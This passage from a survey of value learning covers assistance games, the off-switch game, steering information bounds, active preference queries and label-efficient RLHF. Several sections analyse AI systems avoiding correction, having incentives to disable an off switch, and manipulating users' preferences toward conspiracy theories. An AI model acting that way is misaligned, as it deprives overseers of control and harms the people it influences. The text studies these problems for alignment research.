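The argument counts most against the most demanding form of value learning. Christiano's essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, on the website Arbital, describes two ends of a spectrum. *Ambitious value learning* looks for one reward function that is good for all futures. A system with this function could keep pursuing a person's goals after her death or, if humanity disappeared, rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. *Narrow value learning* looks for what the person wants now, including her subgoals, such as making an appointment on Tuesday that inconveniences nobody or fixing a bug without introducing another.

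Christiano thinks the ambitious version is hard because it has to cover technologies that don't exist yet and questions that people answer inconsistently, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. He doubts that there is always a unified "what I want" to discover. But a machine could eventually make far better long-term plans than any human, and a system that only helps with this week's tasks might seem unable to use that ability.

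Christiano replies that people's present goals already include staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and finding out what they want. A system could pursue these goals with all its ingenuity, and keep asking people as circumstances change, without first settling any deep ethical question. The narrow approach is therefore more ambitious than it sounds, because the system would need a very reliable concept of "staying in control". Christiano also admits that the link between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems is poorly understood.

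### Watching, teaching and correcting

Ines plants two seedlings while her robot gardener watches, and then the robot plants the rest. It has time to plant 90 roses, 90 tomato plants, or 50 of each. Each rose is worth θ to her and each tomato plant 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, works through the same problem with paperclips and staples.

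Say θ is 0.49, so that Ines very slightly prefers tomatoes. Under classical IRL, the robot assumes that she plants as she would if she were alone. She plants two tomatoes, and the robot learns only that θ is below 0.5. If it considered all values equally likely beforehand, its average estimate of θ is now 0.25, so it plants 90 tomatoes. They are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50.

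*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* turns the situation into a game in which both players receive Ines's reward, but only she knows what it is. Researchers now usually call such games *assistance games*. The robot always aims to serve her, so learning that she wants coffee in the morning doesn't make it want coffee itself. Ines now has a reason to teach the robot. If she plants one rose and one tomato, she gives up 0.02 on her own two plants, but the robot infers that θ is close to 0.5 and plants 50 of each, which gains her 4.1. She does best to plant one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). Her single action then gives the robot an average of 1.39 bits of information about θ, instead of 1.

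Teaching improves the result here by only about 0.4% on average over all values of θ. It had a clear advantage when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated navigation tasks with 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator who acted as an expert went straight to the best area and stayed there. A demonstrator who chose her route to teach the robot also visited the other good areas, and the robot then lost less reward when it acted alone.

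Teaching also requires the person and the robot to agree on what her actions mean. If Ines plants two tomatoes to mean "that's enough tomatoes, now do the roses", a robot that takes them as her preference will plant 90 tomatoes instead of roses. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studies a person who is still discovering which option she likes best. In that setting, actions chosen purely to communicate can make learning as efficient as possible, but the results can be arbitrarily bad if the robot interprets them differently from how she meant them.

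The robot can also let Ines correct it without inferring θ. It starts with a few plants of each kind, and she says "more roses" or "no more tomatoes" as the beds fill up. After forty tomato plants, she may not want any more. A fixed θ can't represent that, because it gives the ninetieth plant the same value as the first.

| Treatment | What it assumes about Ines | What the designer must supply | Does the robot ask? |
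|---|---|---|---|
| Classical IRL | She acts for her own reward, perfectly or with errors of a known form | The candidate rewards and a model of how she chooses | No, it watches and then acts |
| Cooperative IRL | She knows her fixed reward and acts partly to teach | The candidate rewards and a shared understanding of what her actions signal | Yes, if the answer is worth more than the question costs |
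| Correction along the way | She notices mistakes in time and usually pushes in the right direction | A safe way to start and a rule for responding to complaints | Only if the designer builds in questions |

### How much information steering needs

A system that people steer needs information about their preferences only for the situations it encounters. Suppose that droughts, pests and new plants could put Ines's garden into 1,000 different situations, and that she would rate each on a 100-level scale. The full list of ratings could contain 6,644 bits of information. But if only 20 of those situations arise this year, with a choice between two actions in each, 20 yes-or-no answers are enough for the year.

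This approach still takes work from Ines, who has to judge each action with all its consequences, and the robot will need more answers next year. It also needs information beforehand about places it should never go, such as where the gas pipes run.

Control theory has an exact result on how much information steering takes, called the *data-rate theorem*. Consider a system whose error X is multiplied by a at every step:

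$$X_{n+1} = aX_n + Z_n - U_n$$

Here Z is a random disturbance and U is the controller's correction. With a = 1.5 and no corrections, an error of 1 grows to more than 3,300 in 20 steps. Now let a sensor send the controller R bits per step. The controller knows that the error lies in some interval. Each step stretches the interval by a factor of a, and R bits divide it into 2^R parts, so the uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is greater than a. The controller therefore needs

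$$R > \log_2 |a|$$

which is about 0.585 bits per step for a = 1.5.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies a sensor that sends one message from a fixed list at each step. The paper proves that the shortest list that can stabilize the system has one more message than the whole-number part of a. Two messages, "too far left" and "too far right", are enough for any a from 1 up to, but not including, 2. Suppose a = 1.5 and the controller knows that the error is at most 40 and that disturbances are at most 1. It corrects by 30 in the direction opposite to the reported error, and the next error is at most 31. Repeating this brings the bound down towards 4, although the controller never learns the exact error.

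If disturbances have no upper limit, a rare shock can push the error far outside the range the controller assumes, so its corrections are too small. Kostina and colleagues' controller therefore uses an occasional message to check whether the error is still in range. If it isn't, the controller widens the range until it includes the error again.

For linear systems with many variables and no noise, *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the general rule that the bits needed per step are the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the error growth factors, counting only the unstable directions. If a system has 100 independent variables, and the error doubles each step in one, grows by a factor of 1.5 in another and dies out by itself in the rest, the system needs just over 1.58 bits per step.

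The data-rate theorem serves here as an illustration and proves nothing about values. It assumes that the engineer knows the target and the growth factor, and that the sensor is accurate. Nobody has measured such a growth factor for an AI system's errors about human preferences, or shown that those errors grow in this way at all. Experiments with language models have found that fresh feedback works better than feedback collected in advance, but that is a separate finding. Still, the theorem makes it plausible that the information needed for steering can depend on how fast errors grow, and hardly at all on how long a complete description of the goal would be.

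### Blocking feedback and asking for it

Another essay on Arbital explains why the obvious design for a steerable system may lead the system to work against attempts to correct it. In this design, the system maximises its current estimate of the reward and updates the estimate whenever feedback arrives. In the essay's example, a robot has to deliver an item and assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting it at home and a 40% probability to him wanting it at the office. Delivering it to the right place earns a reward of 1, and delivering it to the wrong place earns 0. The robot adopts the more likely reward function, "home", and detects that its route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch.

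If the robot judges trips by "home", one that avoids the restaurant is worth 1, while one that passes it is worth only 0.6 because the user may send the robot to the office. The robot would therefore accept a detour that lowers the trip's value by up to 0.4 just to avoid being corrected.

The problem disappears if the robot's goal stays fixed as "whatever the user wants" and only its beliefs about what he wants change. Avoiding the user is then worth 0.6 and meeting him is worth 1. This requires the goal to account for what the robot will learn later, as well as what it has already learned. Alternatively, the robot could learn the user's preferences about its own conduct. If asked whether the robot should avoid him, the user would certainly say no.

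Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a general result of this kind. A robot can take an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let her decide. A rational human allows it only if U is positive. Letting her decide is then never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is better by

$$\Delta = \min\{E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}$$

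Suppose Ines's robot is considering whether to cut down an old pear tree. It estimates a 70% chance that this would be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −10. Cutting down the tree at once is worth 4 on average, while leaving the decision to her is worth 7.

This depends on how well she decides. If she makes the right decision with probability q, asking her is worth 10q − 3, so the robot should defer only if q is above 70%. Once it is 95% sure that she wants the tree gone, it should defer only if she is right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.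 The system's uncertainty therefore protects human control, but this protection weakens as the system becomes more confident, even mistakenly.

By the same arithmetic, an answer is worth 0.4 to the delivery robot, so it should ask if the burden on the user is less than that. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to assistants based on language models. Its method, REVOIR, lists what the user might mean, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much better the assistant could act afterwards. This differs from counting the bits of information an answer provides, because a question about the user's favourite colour could yield several bits without helping with the delivery.

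The method also accounts for people's ability to correct a system after it acts. Suppose answering a question lowers the user's utility by 0.05, while redirecting a wrong delivery lowers it by 0.1 and does no other harm. If he has to step in 40% of the time, acting first lowers his utility by only 0.04 on average, so the robot shouldn't ask. In a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users, though, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts what real people mean.

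Language models don't reliably work this out by themselves. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when they spent more effort on reasoning. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models a person's plan and found that none of them asked about the person's goals without being told to.

### A game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

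Early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with far more goals in a version of Minecraft, a block-building computer game. The person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, the score goes up by 1, and each incorrect action lowers it by 1. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, so identifying the right one would take about 1,329 bits of information if all were equally likely.

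The assistant doesn't need all those bits before it can help. Once the person has marked the outline of the house, it can dig the foundation without knowing anything about the roof. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next actions, and searches for moves that would help given its uncertainty. Laidlaw and colleagues also had to model the person, so they combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted real players badly and built much faster than people do.

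With a simulated builder, AssistanceZero reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper saved only about four actions. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero removed other wrong blocks itself after they had removed one or two.

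This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals. It is weaker evidence that they improve on RLHF, because the assistant trained by imitation corresponds only to RLHF's supervised stage, which comes before learning from comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game. The builders also had a complete and unchanging plan, so the experiment didn't cover people who are unsure what they want.

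### When the person can't see or doesn't know

A system steered by human feedback depends on the quality of that feedback, and people may be unable to judge what a very capable system proposes. One reply is that by the time a system has only incomprehensible questions left, it has probably learned the simple and most important preferences, and people could use AI tools to understand the rest. This assumes that the hard questions come last. Missing information can also be enough to cause trouble. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the system each see only part of the situation, the system can have an incentive to disable its off switch, even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, if Ines's robot has seen rot inside the pear tree and can't show it to her, felling the tree may serve her better than waiting for her to refuse because the leaves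 look healthy.

The comparison with the ship also fails because the captain knows where the harbour is, while Ines may not know what garden she wants until she has seen part of it. Christiano answers that a system could use her present preferences to help her deliberate, for instance by removing what she would recognise as mistakes. What is valuable could then be defined as what she would judge valuable after extensive deliberation. The problem then becomes keeping that deliberation on course.

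Corrections also can't teach a system a preference it has no way to represent. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot whose model of preferences leaves out something the person cares about can keep making suboptimal choices indefinitely. If Ines's robot has no concept of scent, her complaint about scentless roses may teach it to plant fewer roses.

### When the system changes the preferences it measures

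An AI system can make a person easier to satisfy by changing what he wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of an environment so that the system's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the state. In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and values it at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. By the third, the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him.

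Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. All eight have serious flaws. Five of them show the range:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Later approval outweighs his first objection, so the system converts him |
| Bob's at the end | A single step of influence is already worthwhile |
| Bob's at the start | The system holds him to views he might have outgrown |
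| Bob's as he would have become without the system | The system can't help him to improve on that |
| Every possible version of Bob's, each compared with doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

They place standard RLHF closest to the second row, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Relying on initial preferences can also go wrong, though less obviously. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition leads him to become one, and he then hates his new life.

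Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow manipulation but favours clickbait, which raises engagement today and reduces trust later. With a long horizon, the system takes that lost trust into account, but converting Bob can become worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that most people would welcome. The mathematics alone is therefore not enough to identify which influence is legitimate, just as behaviour alone wasn't enough to separate Nora's preferences from her mistakes.

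*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences away from how they would have developed under a baseline policy. The limits allow gradual change and could prevent large, rapid shifts. But someone has to choose the baseline, and nobody can observe how a person's preferences would have developed under it.

Fresh feedback may not reveal the problem. After Bob's conversion, retraining the system on his current preferences would only confirm that he wants more conspiracy theories. People may also fail to notice an attempt to influence them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants rated good and harmful options before and after talking to either a neutral AI agent or a manipulative one. Afterwards, they gave similar ratings to the neutral and manipulative agents.

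## Experiments on which questions and which kinds of feedback are most informative

People have limited time to give feedback, so researchers have tested which questions and which kinds of feedback help a system learn fastest. Most of these experiments use robots, driving simulators or small grid worlds, with simulated people or a few volunteers.

### Reading every reaction as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make very different kinds of feedback comparable by treating each piece as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody listed the options. The robot needs to know what the options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for, because the reward function only scores behaviour. The robot then assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function.

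Suppose Marta's robot is carrying soup to the table, and a rug lies in the way. The robot can cross the rug, take a detour that costs her 2, or stop at the edge of the rug, which is worth 0. Getting the soup is worth 0, 3, 6 or 9 to her, and having the robot cross the rug costs her 1, 4, 7 or 10. That makes 16 possible reward functions. If Marta never makes mistakes, her feedback narrows them down as follows:

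| What Marta does | What she could have done | What follows | Reward functions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she prefers the detour to the rug | Say the opposite | The rug costs more than the detour | 12 |
| Nudges the robot from the rug onto the detour | Leave it on the rug | The rug costs more than the detour | 12 |
| Presses the off switch at the edge of the rug | Let the robot carry on | The rug costs more than the soup is worth | 10 |
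| Carries the soup round the rug herself | Cross the rug or stop | The rug costs more than the detour, and so does going without soup | 9 |

The comparison and the nudge give no information about the soup, because both routes end at the table. Pressing the off switch does give information about it, because pressing it means no soup. If Marta gives the demonstration and also presses the switch on another day, six reward functions remain possible.

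The result depends heavily on which options the robot thinks Marta had. Suppose it takes into account that she could have nudged it instead of pressing the switch. A nudge would have brought her the soup by the detour, so a rational Marta would press the switch only if she didn't want soup at all. That leaves four reward functions. Jeon and colleagues call this kind of inference *meta-choice*, and their simulations suggest that it can extract more information from the same feedback. But Marta may have pressed the switch because it was closest. If the soup is worth 6 to her and the rug carries a penalty of 7, the robot has ruled out her true reward function. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that whenever a robot has to guess the options, a wrong guess can make its inference worse.

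The same method works for feedback that people don't usually think of as a choice. A robot could obey "keep off the rug" by standing still in the kitchen, but if the speaker had wanted that, she would have said so. A spotless carpet in a busy house suggests that people have been walking around it. Praise and blame also need interpreting. People tend to praise a robot for doing better than they expected, so praise doesn't measure reward directly.

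### Two rules for choosing a question

A robot with a model of this kind can also work out what to ask. Unlike the optimal designs that a learner can compute in advance, the two rules here choose each question in light of the earlier answers. *Volume removal* picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most probability from the candidate reward functions. For a choice between A and B, its score is

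$$V = 1 - P(A)^2 - P(B)^2$$

where P(A) is the probability the robot gives to the answer A, averaged over all the candidates. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the robot thinks both answers are equally likely. *Information gain* picks the question with the highest mutual information between the answer and the reward function. This measure subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the robot knew the reward function, which is large when the person herself finds the options hard to tell apart.

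Volume removal makes no such subtraction, so it can choose questions that reveal nothing, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) show in *Asking Easy Questions*. If the robot shows someone the same movement twice and asks which she prefers, each answer has a probability of 50%. The question therefore gets the maximum score of 0.5, although the answer gives 0 bits of information. They prove that questions with identical options are always among the best by this rule. They explain that the rule had worked in earlier studies only because the computer's search usually missed these questions and found more informative ones instead.

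Even when the options differ, volume removal can choose questions that people can't answer. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite. The robot asks whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which divides the possibilities in half, but she can't see the difference. If each metre per second away from her favourite speed lowers her reward by 1, and β = 1, her answer gives about 0.007 bits of information. Asking her to choose between 2.5 and 7.5 also divides the possibilities in half, but her answer gives about 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

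Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on four simulated tasks, which included driving near another car, tossing objects into baskets and reaching around obstacles with a robot arm. They drew 100 random reward functions, simulated the answers, and had the robot pick its questions from 500,000 possibilities. The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. Letting them answer "about equal" improved volume removal, because identical options no longer got the top score. The robot still learned faster with information gain.

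They then tested both rules on real people, with 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced which question. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end of the simulations, the researchers showed participants one movement optimised for each learned reward function, and participants significantly preferred the movement based on the information-gain questions.

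These groups were small, and the participants had first ranked the features in order of importance, which was meant to make their answers more consistent. People who haven't thought about their preferences may find even the "easy" questions hard. When information gain is used to choose questions, the estimate of how easy a question is depends entirely on the assumed model of human choice, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge.

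Both rules pick the best next question without planning further ahead. With information gain, the robot loses relatively little by this. Bıyık and colleagues proved that if it asks three times as many questions as an ideal sequence would contain, it learns at least 95% as much, ignoring errors from approximating the probabilities.

### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty from each question's expected information gain. The penalty can reflect how long the question takes to answer or how many similar questions the person has already seen. The robot asks the question with the highest resulting score, and the researchers prove that it should stop exactly when even that score is negative. If every question has a penalty of 0.1 bits, the robot stops once no question is expected to yield that much. A given question yields less, on average, the more answers the robot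 already has, so the robot has little reason to ask a poor question now in the hope of a better one later.

In simulations, the stopping rule came close to the highest achievable value of information minus cost. But the researchers had set the cost so that the robot would stop roughly when its estimates levelled off. The test therefore shows that the rule can carry over to new simulated users, but it doesn't show how many bits of information would justify taking a minute of someone's time.

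### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

A robot can use the same calculation to decide what kind of feedback to request. Jeon and colleagues tested this in grid worlds of 25 × 25 squares, where the reward depended on three unknown weights. At each of ten steps, the robot asked for either a demonstration or a comparison, whichever it expected to leave fewer candidate weights. They repeated this for 50 true reward functions and measured regret in four grids that the robot hadn't learned from.

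With demonstrations alone, the robot improved quickly and then stopped improving. With comparisons alone, it improved more slowly but ended up with a more precise estimate. When it could choose between them, it reached lower regret than with demonstrations alone, and in fewer steps than with comparisons alone. One likely reason is that after a few demonstrations, the remaining candidates all predict similar behaviour, so another demonstration adds little, while a comparison can target exactly where they still differ. However, the simulated people made no mistakes, and a demonstration and a comparison each counted as one step, though a demonstration would take a real person longer.

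Other researchers had already chosen this order by hand, starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues did so for Atari games in 2018, and Palan and colleagues for robot movements in 2019. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a 2022 journal article by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, uses the same order.

A case study by Jeon and colleagues combines three kinds of feedback to teach a robot arm to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. The designer first wrote down weights for these goals that worked in two training scenes. Many other weights would have produced the same movements there, but some of them brought the arm too close to the person or the table in two new scenes. After the designer improved one of the robot's movements and made one comparison, every set of weights still consistent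 with the feedback produced the right movement in all four scenes.

### Why unlimited comparisons beat demonstrations

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who knows the reward function and chooses what to show the learner. They prove that with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible reward functions than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do.

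Comparisons can express everything the other kinds of feedback can. A demonstration shows that one course of action is at least as good as every other course from the same starting point, and a person could convey the same information by answering comparisons. Comparisons can also rank two courses that nobody would demonstrate. When Marta carries the soup round the rug, nine reward functions remain possible. If she also says she would rather the robot stopped than crossed the rug, only six remain.

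The result assumes that the person never errs, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the teacher can compare any two trajectories, even ones with different starting points. It leaves out the information in people's mistakes, which can show how much worse one option is than another. The word "strictly" also requires that at least one comparison reveal something the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply, which isn't always the case. For example, Larian and colleagues allow a correction to replace the robot's course with any better one from the same starting point. Every course in Marta's kitchen starts at the same place, so such corrections would leave the same six reward functions as comparisons.

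The order was different with little feedback. In a small grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback at random and measured what share of the possible weights remained. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every amount of feedback, and comparisons came close only from about 15 pieces. Comparisons had not overtaken demonstrations by 20 pieces, although Larian and colleagues describe them as doing so as the amount of feedback grows.

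A single demonstration can be as informative as many comparisons because it contains many choices. Someone who takes ten steps through a grid, with four possible moves at each step, turns down three alternatives ten times. If she acts optimally, her choices imply up to 30 statements that one option is at least as good as another, though many may be redundant. A comparison gives only one, and if the learner picks the pair at random, the two options may differ only in ways that hardly matter. In Larian and colleagues' grids containing lava, few random pairs differed in whether the agent touched the lava, so the learner got less information from comparisons than from emergency stops, which tended to come just before the agent stepped into it.

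Choosing the comparisons well would narrow the gap, and so would counting the person's time instead of the pieces of feedback. Good demonstrations also aren't always available. For example, people often find it difficult to demonstrate a task on a robot with many joints, as Bıyık and colleagues note.

The choice of environment matters as well as the kind of feedback. Larian and colleagues' teaching method first picks the layouts that reveal the most about the reward, then picks the feedback within them. With 40 grid layouts for teaching and 10 held back for testing, the method led to zero regret on the test layouts for every kind of feedback. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random over the layouts led to substantially higher regret. A robot couldn't use this method to choose its own questions, though, because the teacher has to know the reward function already.

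### Asking for the reason

Another way to get more from a comparison is to ask why the person chose as she did. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* tests this with mushrooms described by six features, such as colour, smell and weight. The person says which of two mushrooms she prefers, which value she prefers for each feature, and which features mattered to her choice. The learner assumes that any feature she didn't say mattered was irrelevant to this choice. It then creates extra comparisons by swapping the irrelevant features between the two mushrooms while keeping her answer the same. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and only one mattered, a single answer becomes 32 comparisons.

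These 32 answers all rest on the same assumption about what she left out, so they are not independent. Suppose Alice, who has a weight of −5 on stops and −3 on night flights, picks a non-stop night flight over a day flight with one stop. Asked why, she says that it was non-stop. The method adds a second comparison, in which she prefers a non-stop day flight to a night flight with a stop, and this happens to be correct. But a learner that fits the Bradley-Terry model to both comparisons will estimate a weight of 0 on night flights, because she prefers the non-stop flight whichever one leaves at night. This is better than concluding that she likes flying at night, but she would still dislike many of the flights the learner picked. She cared about flying at night, but didn't mention it because it didn't decide her choice.

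With simulated people who always answered correctly, the method learned an accurate reward function from fewer mushroom pairs than ordinary comparisons required. The advantage was greatest when only one feature mattered, which is also when the learner can make the most swaps. The method also did better than ordinary comparisons in a flight-booking task with descriptions written by real people. In a separate user study, the richer questions didn't significantly increase the effort people put into answering, though the study may have missed a real difference.

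### Four kinds of feedback on one budget

Combining several kinds of feedback raises the problem of how much weight to give each. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) train one neural network to estimate the reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. Each kind has its own model of how a person's reward function leads to that feedback. For example, the model for stops assumes that a person becomes more likely to stop the agent as its mistakes add up. These models determine how strongly each piece of feedback counts, so the designer doesn't have to set the weights by hand.

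Baur and colleagues used simulated feedback throughout and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. In their main test, on three small grids, policies learned from all four kinds of feedback together scored between 95 and 100, higher than those learned from any single kind. But the combination also had far more data, with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration on each grid, while each single kind had only its own share of these.

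They therefore ran a second test in which every method used the same number of pieces of feedback, 64 on the grids and 256 on a simulated moon landing. They also searched for the best way to divide each total among the kinds of feedback.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Demonstrations and ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 45 | 62 | 17 | 99 | 62 |
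| Grid with sparse rewards | 70 | 61 | 65 | 15 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 75 | 45 | 59 | 42 | 56 | 46 |
| Moon landing | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 101 | 112 |

Much of the advantage of using all four kinds of feedback disappeared on the grids, and on two of them the combination did worse than comparisons alone. Demonstrations and ratings worked very well together on the first two grids but not on the third. Nearly all the methods scored close to 100 on two easier control tasks, so those tasks didn't help to separate them.

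The scores are also noisy, with standard errors of around 10 points for most methods on the first two grids. A single demonstration scored 80 on the cliff grid in the main test, but demonstrations scored only 45 here, even though the budget allowed more than one. Tuning and chance may therefore explain some of the differences. The budget also counts a demonstration and a press of a stop button as one piece of feedback each, though they don't take equal effort.

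Combining kinds of feedback offers some protection when the learner is wrong about how people give one of them. Baur and colleagues made one kind much less reliable than the learner assumed, using the same amounts of feedback as in their main test. When comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable, the combination kept at least 90% of its normal score on the cliff and sparse-reward grids. When demonstrations were unreliable, it kept only 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse-reward grid. The learner had only one demonstration in each grid, but it treated the demonstrator as a near-perfect expert when she was acting almost at random, and the 384 other pieces of feedback were not enough to correct the error.

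## Experiments on how many preference labels language models need

Language models answer questions on many subjects, including code, law and poetry, so training one takes far more human feedback than training a kitchen robot. Developers often collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons between pairs of answers, each called a *label*. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing the number of labels needed more than tenfold by changing when the model learns and which answers the rater compares.

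### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

The Google DeepMind researchers started with a 9-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma. It had gone through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, but not RLHF. For each of 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, a simulated rater chose between two of the model's answers.

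The rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the difference in scores into a probability of choosing each answer, and then chose at random according to those probabilities. Asghari and colleagues measured progress by averaging, over 1,000 new prompts, the rater's probability of choosing the trained model's answer over the original model's. They call this average the win rate, and a model that has learned nothing scores 50%.

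They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Which model writes the answers | When training happens | Which two answers the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Once, after all the labels are in | Two at random |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained model | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Two at random |
| Online | The current model | After every 64 labels | Two at random out of 16 |
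| Information-directed | The current model | After every 64 labels | The two out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

In online training, the policy was known to improve for a while and then collapse. Each update makes the policy more likely to give an answer if the reward model estimates that the answer has more than a 50% chance of beating its rival, and less likely if the chance is lower. An answer with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5), and its rival gets −0.3. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every signal. Adding 0.01, for example, would change these two signals to +0.31 and −0.29. Stopping training early or slowing the learning also helped, but both led to lower win rates.

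### Finding the most uncertain comparison

To choose a pair, the algorithm estimates where its reward model might be wrong. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts rewards separately. The networks each have a fixed random part and a part that learns from the labels, so their predictions differ at first and converge where the labels leave little doubt. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm picks the pair for which the 100 predicted probabilities vary most.

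The table applies this rule to some simple cases. The last column gives the mutual information between the label and the correct network, assuming each of the 100 networks is equally likely to be correct.

| Predicted chance that answer A beats answer B | Variance | Bits from the label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% according to every network | 0 | 0 |
| 99% according to every network | 0 | 0 |
| 60% according to half, 40% according to the rest | 0.01 | 0.03 |
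| 95% according to half, 5% according to the rest | 0.20 | 0.71 |

One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, while "positive" and "Neutral" had the most. The variance rule thus avoids the main flaw of volume removal, which is that it can favour a pair of identical options.

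### Fresh answers and informative pairs

The tenfold saving is the combined effect of two changes. Online training with random pairs did much better than offline training, and choosing the pairs improved the results again. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous.

Comparing online with information-directed training is a fairly clean test of pair selection, because little else changes apart from the networks that estimate uncertainty. Comparing offline with online training is harder to interpret, because the online algorithm also trains the policy on the answers that its reward model ranks highest and lowest out of 16, while the offline algorithm trains it on two random answers. Part of the online gain may therefore come from better use of the reward model rather than from labels on fresh answers.

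Selecting pairs has not helped in every experiment. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested selection with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. For models with up to 7 billion parameters, selection was no better overall than picking pairs at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They selected prompts where the model's answers were unpredictable, then chose the pair with the largest estimated difference in reward. This is very different from the variance rule used at Google DeepMind, so the result doesn't test that rule, but it is a good reason not to assume that every selection rule will help.

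*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules on the same prompts. Thirty language models wrote the answers, and another language model judged them. The researchers then used the resulting pairs to train a policy with DPO and to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on standard benchmarks.

| How the pair was chosen | Policy | Reward model |
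|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest gap in quality that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One answer from a large model and one from a small model, without a judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

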